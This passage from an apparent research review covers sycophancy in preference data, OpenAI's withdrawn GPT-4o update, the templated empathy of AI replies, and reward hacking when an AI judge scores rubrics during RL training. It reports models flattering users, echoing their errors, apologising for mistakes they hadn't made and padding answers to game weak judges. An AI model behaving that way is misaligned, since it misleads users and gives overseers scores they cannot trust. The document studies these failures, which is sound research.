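The flaw may make the experiment more relevant to honesty and empathy, although it tested neither. Raters who score those qualities are somewhat like the reward model without the passage, because they lack information that more time wouldn't give them.

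### Do raters reward agreement?

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, RLHF could teach models to be sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped answers win.

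Another test used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but it still scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them, but some found those answers more convincing.

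The effects of training were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes, but it already did both to some extent beforehand. Using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced some forms of sycophancy. Answers improved further when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the start of each conversation the reward model scored, so the reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

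Those findings come from models and data that are several years old. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other collections. They note that agreement is often the right response because users are often right. They therefore had an AI judge score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

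| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | More agreeable answer's share of wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

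Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. The preference looks more substantial in the last column, which is calculated from the others. In the first two collections, when the answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found an effect of roughly the same size, but the newer figure doesn't hold other qualities equal, and answers that agree more may also be better in other ways. Training on many thousands of comparisons could amplify a slight but consistent preference, but the researchers didn't train a model on these collections, so the study can't show whether it does.

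Chatbot Arena also has an important exception, which is invalid user claims about moral or personal matters. For these, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by a margin of 23.4 points. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.2 points. The 23.4 figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so it could be off by about 15 points. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid moral or personal claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether ratings reward flattery seems to depend on the raters and the subject.

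### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

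*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several changes were made at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

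OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to block a release over concerns like these even when user trials look favourable.

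This is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment in one respect, because it happened in a product with 500 million weekly users. But it concerns approval from users rather than paid raters. A paid rater judges an answer to someone else's question, or plays the part of a user, while a person clicking thumbs-up is often reacting to an answer about their own life. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that the reading experiment shows the same for feedback from paid raters.

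Information about the user can also make a model sycophantic, in addition to the effects of training. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find a broad effect when they tested 14 models on messages that invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a developer's choices can apparently nearly eliminate this behaviour, at least on these tests.

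### What sycophantic answers do to users

High ratings for sycophantic answers are more worrying if those answers don't help the people who receive them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, compares how people rate such answers with how the answers affect them. The researchers first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

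They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who used a sycophantic model were afterwards less inclined to act for the benefit of others, but they rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Higher ratings therefore went with less benefit, the case where selecting for ratings does the most harm in the earlier calculation on Goodhart's law. The experiments measured intentions, which don't always lead to action, so the effect on people's relationships could be smaller than these results suggest.

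This result may differ from the weak preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in existing ratings because the two studies covered different situations. Most conversations in the rating collections aren't about personal conflicts, and most of the people rating them had no stake in the answer. In Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own prompts, the large margin for invalid moral and personal claims is fairly consistent with the experiments. If that margin holds up in a larger sample, developers who want ratings of empathy or moral advice should be most cautious about ratings from the person who received the response.

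Grading empathy by human approval is particularly difficult. Only the recipient knows whether a reply made them feel understood, but a reply can do that while encouraging them to behave badly. Their rating is therefore good evidence of perceived empathy but poor evidence of whether the advice was good.

### Dishonesty or selection?

Some of this behaviour looks like dishonesty. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to analyse 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly, but named the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often went along with the mistake. One that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as a poem by Sylvia Plath when the user said it was hers. In another test, the researchers challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 apologised on 98% of the questions for a mistake it hadn't made. These statements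 contradict the answers the models gave without pressure, and the MASK benchmark counts similar contradictions as lies.

The same behaviour also has an innocent explanation. A user's claim is evidence, and a model that gives it too much weight may have changed its answer rather than concealed it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to decide how far a model should defer to its user. Deference is a less plausible explanation for the poems, because the model could name the right poet from the text alone. Still, a model trained on conversations may continue from whatever the user has assumed, without representing that the user is wrong and wants to be told they are right.

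The evidence of dishonesty is weaker in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their reading model usually lacked the information to know which answer was right, so it often had no belief about the answer to contradict. It already invented quotations before RLHF, and training may only have favoured the ones that scored well, as best-of-n sampling does. The programming results also fit this explanation.

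Someone who sees dishonesty in the results could reply that the main problem is the invented quotations. A student who guesses an answer and then makes up quotations to defend it is dishonest about the quotations, even if unsure of the answer. A model would be dishonest in this way only if it internally represented the quotations as false. The detection technique's failure on the misleading programs doesn't settle whether it did, because the technique may have missed a signal and the researchers didn't apply it to the quotations.

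Researchers could test this more directly with MASK's method, by showing the model the passage and one of its own invented quotations and asking, with no reward for persuasion, whether the passage contains the quotation. If the model consistently answered no but kept using such quotations in its arguments, selection alone would describe the behaviour less well. If it answered yes, or answered at random, the invented quotations would be errors that training had reinforced.

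## Why do raters find AI answers more empathic than human ones?

When raters don't know who wrote a supportive message, they usually find language models' messages more empathic than people's. This may be because training on human approval taught the models to write better support, or because it taught them which phrases earn high ratings.

### How large is the difference?

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from other people. It draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), all 19 comparisons in that meta-analysis favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI message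 would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

The difference looks larger in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. Chatbots got significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them. The average difference across the studies that could be combined was 0.87 standard deviations, which gives the chatbot's reply a 73% chance of scoring higher than the health worker's.

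Results varied widely around that average, from 0.99 standard deviations in the clinicians' favour, for questions to dermatologists, to 2.08 in ChatGPT's favour, for patients' complaints. None of the raters had asked the questions themselves, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question about empathy. The one study with an established questionnaire found a difference of 0.15, but it used only four patient emails, so it can't show that better questionnaires would shrink the difference elsewhere.

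Dermatologists also did better than Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 in a study where researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chat transcripts instead of asking for ratings. The dermatologists used more of these expressions in total, although the model expressed compassion more often.

### Did the longer answers win?

The best-known comparison is a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions, and had ChatGPT answer them too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. Howcroft and colleagues put the difference in empathy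 at 1.91 standard deviations.

An article in Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to the length of its replies, which had a median of 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors' replies. The doctors were also volunteering between other duties. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) write that people who reply on Reddit may be trying to inform rather than comfort.

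Some later evidence supports the idea that AI answers seem more empathic because they are longer. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 participants scored replies to nine scenarios for compassion. ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 out of 5, health workers averaged 2.6, and longer replies typically scored higher. But 18 of the 27 replies came from chatbots. If those were also the longer ones, any other shared trait that raised their scores would make length look important. The paper still recommends thorough responses, but these will help only if raters respond to length itself or to what the extra words contain.

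Lee and colleagues controlled for length by asking both the models and the human writer, a research assistant trained in psychology, for replies of 100 to 150 words. The models still got higher empathy ratings. Because one person wrote all the human replies, the result depends partly on how well that person writes.

Gueorguieva and colleagues recruited more writers, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field, and asked them to answer Reddit posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health as a close friend would. Three language models answered the same 101 posts. Then 500 other people scored the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

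| Writer | Average words | Average empathy score | Tactics per reply | Tactics per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 234 | 3.71 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long as the human ones and Llama's were more than a third shorter, yet both scored higher, so length can't explain why the models beat these human writers. Longer replies may still score higher among replies by the same writer.

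A *tactic* is a phrase with a recognisable supportive function, such as validating a feeling, and consecutive phrases with the same function count as one. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows that the models fitted more tactics into the same space. This may also explain their higher ratings, because a rater who looks for signs of empathy would find them more often. With only four groups of writers, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

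The models' advantage here was 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, far smaller than in Ayers's study. The two studies also used different raters and models, but much of the earlier gap probably came from comparing ChatGPT with busy doctors who weren't trying to write supportive messages.

### Ten tactics and a template

Gueorguieva and colleagues identified ten tactics in the models' writing. They later found a pattern in which letters represent seven of these tactics.

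| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Reappraisal | R | "That was out of your control" |
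| Self-disclosure | none | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | none | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | none | "How are you feeling?" |

Each reply becomes a string of letters, and the researchers described the typical string with *regular expressions*, a notation programmers use to search text. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a question mark means "once or not at all", a plus sign means "once or more", and ^ marks the start of the reply. Their longest pattern is:

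`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The reply may open with an expression of emotion. It then paraphrases and validates, may add another emotional or encouraging phrase, and alternates between advice and reassurance. The paper's example is a GPT-4 Turbo reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm.

| Passage in the reply | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
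| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | X | `X?` |
| Restates the person's rage while playing | P | `[PV]+` |
| "It's understandable" to feel passionate about something enjoyable | V, P | `[PV]+` |
| "it's concerning that" | X | `[XE]?` |
| Restates the extreme reactions and self-harm | P | `[AIP]+` |
| Approves of the person for recognising the problem | V | `[VXER]+` |
| Suggests time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, with reasons | A and I in turn | `[AIP]+` |
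| Points out that it's only a game and that everyone has bad luck | R | `[VXER]+` |
| Suggests talking to someone and seeing a therapist, with reasons | A and I in turn | `[AIP]+` |
| Closes with reminders about well-being and not being alone | Several | Not covered |

The pattern covers 80.8% of this reply. If the model had asked early on what usually set off the anger, the reply wouldn't have matched, because the pattern doesn't include questions.

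The researchers found the pattern in the replies from their first study, so it was bound to fit those fairly well. They then tested it on replies to 1,000 new Reddit posts, written by newer versions of the same models. They compared these with the most upvoted human comment of at least 100 words on each post. The two studies together covered 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones. In the table, a reply counts as matched if it follows the long pattern or a shorter version covers it completely.

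| Writer | Sample | Replies matched | Average share of a matched reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees | Original | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Original | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Original | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | New | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | New | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | New | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | New | 59.9% | 81.1% |

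The models matched less often in the new sample, perhaps partly because of labelling errors. People labelled the tactics in the original replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled those in the new ones. Against the human labels, Claude's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.70 overall, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

The figure for Reddit commenters is very low partly because the pattern leaves out self-disclosure and so excludes many of their comments, not only because the comments vary. The commenters described a similar experience of their own in 68.2% of their comments, compared with 17.2% of the human replies in the original sample and none of the AI replies there.

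The study also compares each model with a group of people. Any of the 27 human writers may have had a formula that a friend would soon recognise, but the published figures don't show whether any did. Such formulas would presumably vary from person to person, whereas models from three developers shared one. All the models had the same short instruction to write as a peer supporter, which may have made them more alike than they are in everyday use.

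### Good support, or what raters reward?

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models get high ratings because they have learned a well-liked template. The paper doesn't report whether human replies that matched the template scored higher than those that didn't, which would test this directly. AI replies scored about 0.46 points higher than human ones and matched the template about 46 percentage points more often. If the template alone explained the higher scores, matching it would have to raise a reply's score by about a full point on the five-point scale.

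Even that result would not show whether the template is good supportive writing, though there are reasons to think it is. Counselling courses teach people to reflect back what they hear and acknowledge feelings. The people with psychology degrees also followed the template more often than Reddit commenters did, although self-disclosure accounts for some of that difference.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). When many people guess an animal's weight, their average is usually closer than most of the guesses, because the errors cancel out. He argues that a language model similarly combines countless human attempts at comfort and loses their individual flaws. This would explain why AI replies are seldom clumsy. However, an animal has one true weight, while people in distress need different things, so a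 reply close to the average of good replies could still be wrong for a particular person.

The template may instead suit the conditions in which people rate it. Raters usually read one reply to someone else's problem and move on. Crowd raters also tend to be generous, so a phrase that sounds caring may be enough, much as "I'm sorry to hear that" can earn a mark in an OSCE. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 such outside raters, who preferred AI replies even to those from trained crisis responders. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate partly because the replies conveyed understanding, validation and care. Both accounts predict this, because phrases that convey care would raise the ratings whether or not they helped anyone.

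Supporters also have little reason to ask questions when raters judge a single reply, because a question helps in the next exchange, which these raters never see. In the original sample, only 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, compared with 10.9% of Llama's and about 1% of Qwen's. A supporter who doesn't ask has to guess whether someone wants advice, company or just to be heard. The task may also have discouraged questions, since the models had to fit a complete answer into 150 words. They may ask more in ordinary conversations.

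### What happens to the people who receive the replies?

If the template is good support, it should help the people who receive it, even after they have seen it many times. Few studies test this. Ong's team reviewed 23 studies, many of them short-term, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column. In the most common design, independent raters judged replies to written scenarios.

Recipients seem to share the raters' preference, at least at first. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht found that people may avoid AI as a source of empathy, but that those who chose it found it more effective at making them feel heard. But feeling heard straight after a message doesn't show that the message did any lasting good.

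Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which an AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but they also cite studies that link sycophantic chatbots to more extreme attitudes and worsening mental health. None of this work, as they describe it, compares the template with another way of writing, so it can't show whether the template helped or harmed anyone.

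A formula is hard to notice the first time. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to recognise the predictable cadence after several conversations, but they didn't test this. *SENSE-7* (2025) provides a dataset for studying how users themselves perceive empathy over sustained conversations with AI. Quartz reports that a review of 295 studies of human therapy, with more than 30,000 patients, found that the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of successful treatment. That bond develops over many sessions, so a rating of one paragraph can't measure it.

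A direct experiment would randomly assign people to a chatbot that follows the template or to one that asks more questions and varies its replies, then follow them for several months. If the template is good support, its users should do at least as well as the others and keep rating it highly. If it mainly appeals to raters, its scores should start high and then fall as users learn to recognise the template, or stay high while its users do no better than the others.

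### Why the same text scores lower with an AI label

AI's advantage shrinks when people know they are reading AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants rated replies that were all written by AI. Participants rated the replies as less empathic when they were labelled as AI-written. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that a person had used AI to help write a reply.

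In the first of these studies, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, which is less than the average advantage of 0.54 for AI-written text. If the two effects add up, openly labelled AI text would still score about 0.20 higher than openly labelled human text. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different experiments.

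Other results vary around that estimate. Howcroft and colleagues cite a report that AI-assisted messages in online emotional-support chats lost their whole advantage once recipients learned that AI was involved. But *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports two experiments, with 641 and 500 people, in which participants judged AI-written support at least as favourably as human-written support. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect a bias against AI, but they didn't find one. The penalty may depend on the situation or on how used to AI people have become.

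Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the penalty. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong explains that empathy between people helps build a relationship they can rely on later. A friend who listens for an hour gives up time and attention, which a chatbot does not. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) similarly argues that people infer from empathy how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. The same words are weaker evidence of this if they take no effort to produce. People may also distrust machines in general, or find it deceptive when something without feelings claims to be sorry.

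The penalty for an AI label is a bias if empathy means responding suitably, because the words are the same with or without the label. If empathy means caring about someone, the label gives raters relevant information, and unlabelled ratings overstate how empathic a model is. Hiding the source makes comparing the texts fairer, but raters can then score only *perceived empathy*. A developer who trains on these ratings rewards text that would seem caring if a person had written it.

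### Does warmth make models less accurate?

Training a model to be warm could also make it less honest or accurate. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training language models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. Any loss of accuracy should therefore appear mainly when a user is wrong.

The template suggests how this could happen. In the new sample, 89% to 96% of replies contained validation, depending on the model, even though the posts ranged from family quarrels to confessions. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that a model that responds the same way to every situation must be ignoring something about each one. In their view, context separates helpful empathy from harmful sycophancy.

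But warmth doesn't have to conflict with accuracy. Validation in their scheme means accepting a feeling, not a factual claim. A chatbot can tell a frightened parent that the fear makes sense and then explain that the vaccine is safe. The conflict arises if training doesn't separate accepting feelings from accepting claims, for instance because raters reward replies that agree with the parent as well as replies that comfort them. Quality and appeal, as used in the earlier calculation on Goodhart's law, would then be negatively related for the users who most need correcting.

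To test whether training a model to be warm makes it sycophantic or less accurate in general, researchers need two comparisons. Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so they should train a second copy in the same way, but towards a neutral or cold tone. They should also ask factual questions with and without a false claim from the user. If the warm model does worse than the original only when the user has made a false claim, the problem is sycophancy. If it does worse on both versions and the cold model doesn't, warmth training has damaged its accuracy more generally.

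The medical comparisons show no such trade-off, but they weren't designed to find one. Ayers's raters scored ChatGPT's replies higher for quality as well as for empathy. A favourable general impression could have raised both scores, as seems to have happened when Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to check facts. Howcroft and colleagues warn that inaccurate medical advice could outweigh any benefit from an empathic tone.

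The most dangerous cases may be ones that these studies rarely include. Quartz describes tests by a Stanford team in which chatbots responded appropriately to only about 80% of prompts that signalled suicidal thoughts. In one, a user mentioned losing a job and asked a question that hinted at a plan, and the chatbot simply answered it. To recognise that danger, a chatbot has to infer what the user hasn't said, and the template's opening paraphrase of the user's words doesn't do this.

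## What happens when a written rubric becomes the training reward?

Developers can also use a rubric directly as the training reward by having an AI judge check each criterion and training a model to raise its total score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares 19 methods of this general kind.

Most of the evidence about how these rewards fail comes from AI judges scoring medical and scientific answers. It applies to human ratings of empathy or honesty only by analogy, because most of the criteria concern facts and people may make different mistakes than AI judges do.

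### How the reward works

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The AI judge decides whether each criterion describes the answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

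The rubric below is invented. It scores a reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the user's worry | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests a practical way to prepare | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Asks what worries the user most | +2 | No | 0 |
| Promises that the presentation will go well | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The weights add up to 12 when their signs are ignored, so the reward is 7/12, or 0.58. Leaving out the promise would raise it to 10/12, or 0.83. An empty reply would score 3/12, because it promises nothing. Other formulas treat penalties differently. One subtracts them and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which would give the empty reply zero.

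During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question without access to the rubric. The judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training can therefore only move the model towards whatever the judge rewards. When the scores rise without a matching improvement in what the rubric was meant to measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

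### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs. Two used medical questions and two used science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. If the training judge's score rises much faster than the panel's, the model has probably learned to satisfy that judge rather than the rubric.

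The researchers measure this with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2. All three models on the panel accept the first and reject the second, and two of them reject the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. This measure is cautious, since counting majority rejections as well would give 50%.

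| | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of these errors would occur even without gaming. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria, while the panel accepted criteria making up only about a quarter of the total weight. Roughly a third of the weak judge's credits must already have been wrong, so the rise in the error rate during training is better evidence of gaming than the rate itself.

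Training with the weak judge still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.316 by step 450. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

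*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a model trained on medical and science rubrics learned to score well with its training judge without writing better answers. The paper proposes leaving random criteria out of the reward at each step.

The panel's accuracy limits what we can conclude from the strong-judge figures. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge 80.1 and 80.2, and the weak judge 74.5 and 76.3. The strong judge was about as accurate as the models checking it, so some of the criteria counted as exploited may be the panel's mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the steady rise under the weak judge, especially since HealthBench scores fell too. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they can't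 tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

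In the same test, letting the model read the rubric raised its score far more than training against the rubric with the weak judge. The panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when the model could read the medical criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Without access to the criteria, the model never scored above 0.38 during several hundred steps of training.

### Three ways judges gave too much credit

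GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The empathy criteria and replies in this table are invented, because the study didn't test empathy.

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Invented criterion | Reply a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Names the user's feeling and what caused it | "You sound really upset." |
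| Reading in something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Tells the user that losing the job wasn't their fault | "Lots of firms are cutting staff at the moment." |
| Accepting related content as the required content | 29.4% | Acknowledges the user's guilt about missing the funeral | "Losing a parent is so painful." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. The similarity may also reflect how GPT-5.4 describes errors, since it explained all of them. The third type, at least, also appeared in Zhu's experiment with science answers, where decoy sentences on the right topic earned credit for points that were missing.

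Each of the invented replies would suit many conversations. If judges make the same errors when grading empathy, a model could earn credit for paying close attention to one person's situation by writing a reply that would suit almost anyone.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them.

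The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The "rubric-free" judges were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they penalise what training had encouraged, so they may have enlarged the preference for the original model. No people took part in this comparison, and some patients might prefer the more complete answer.

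The trained model's overall rating also fell on HealthBench questions, but by only 0.24. The paper links the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in this rating, because the judges didn't use them and the model hadn't trained on them. The questions may have left less room for padding.

### Why rubrics reward added text

Most criteria are met by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An extra sentence can satisfy such a criterion and rarely makes the answer fail one it already meets. Added text is therefore unlikely to lower the score unless the rubric also has criteria that require the absence of errors or padding. Once an answer has failed one of those, further errors don't lower its score on that criterion.

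Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. An answer meets nine of them by making particular points, and the tenth by containing nothing false. A short, accurate answer that makes five of the points scores 0.6. A long answer that makes all nine scores 0.9, even if a dozen other sentences in it are wrong.

The medical rubrics had almost exactly this balance. Mahmoud and colleagues used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of these rubrics. Presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

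| | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Multiplying each change by its share of the weight gives a gain of 13.4 points from presence criteria and a loss of 0.2 from absence criteria, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding things to answers. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% of the relevant criteria satisfied to 60.4%. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

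Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). Padding seems to have added errors mainly by adding claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether training on a rubric with more absence criteria would prevent the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training begins.

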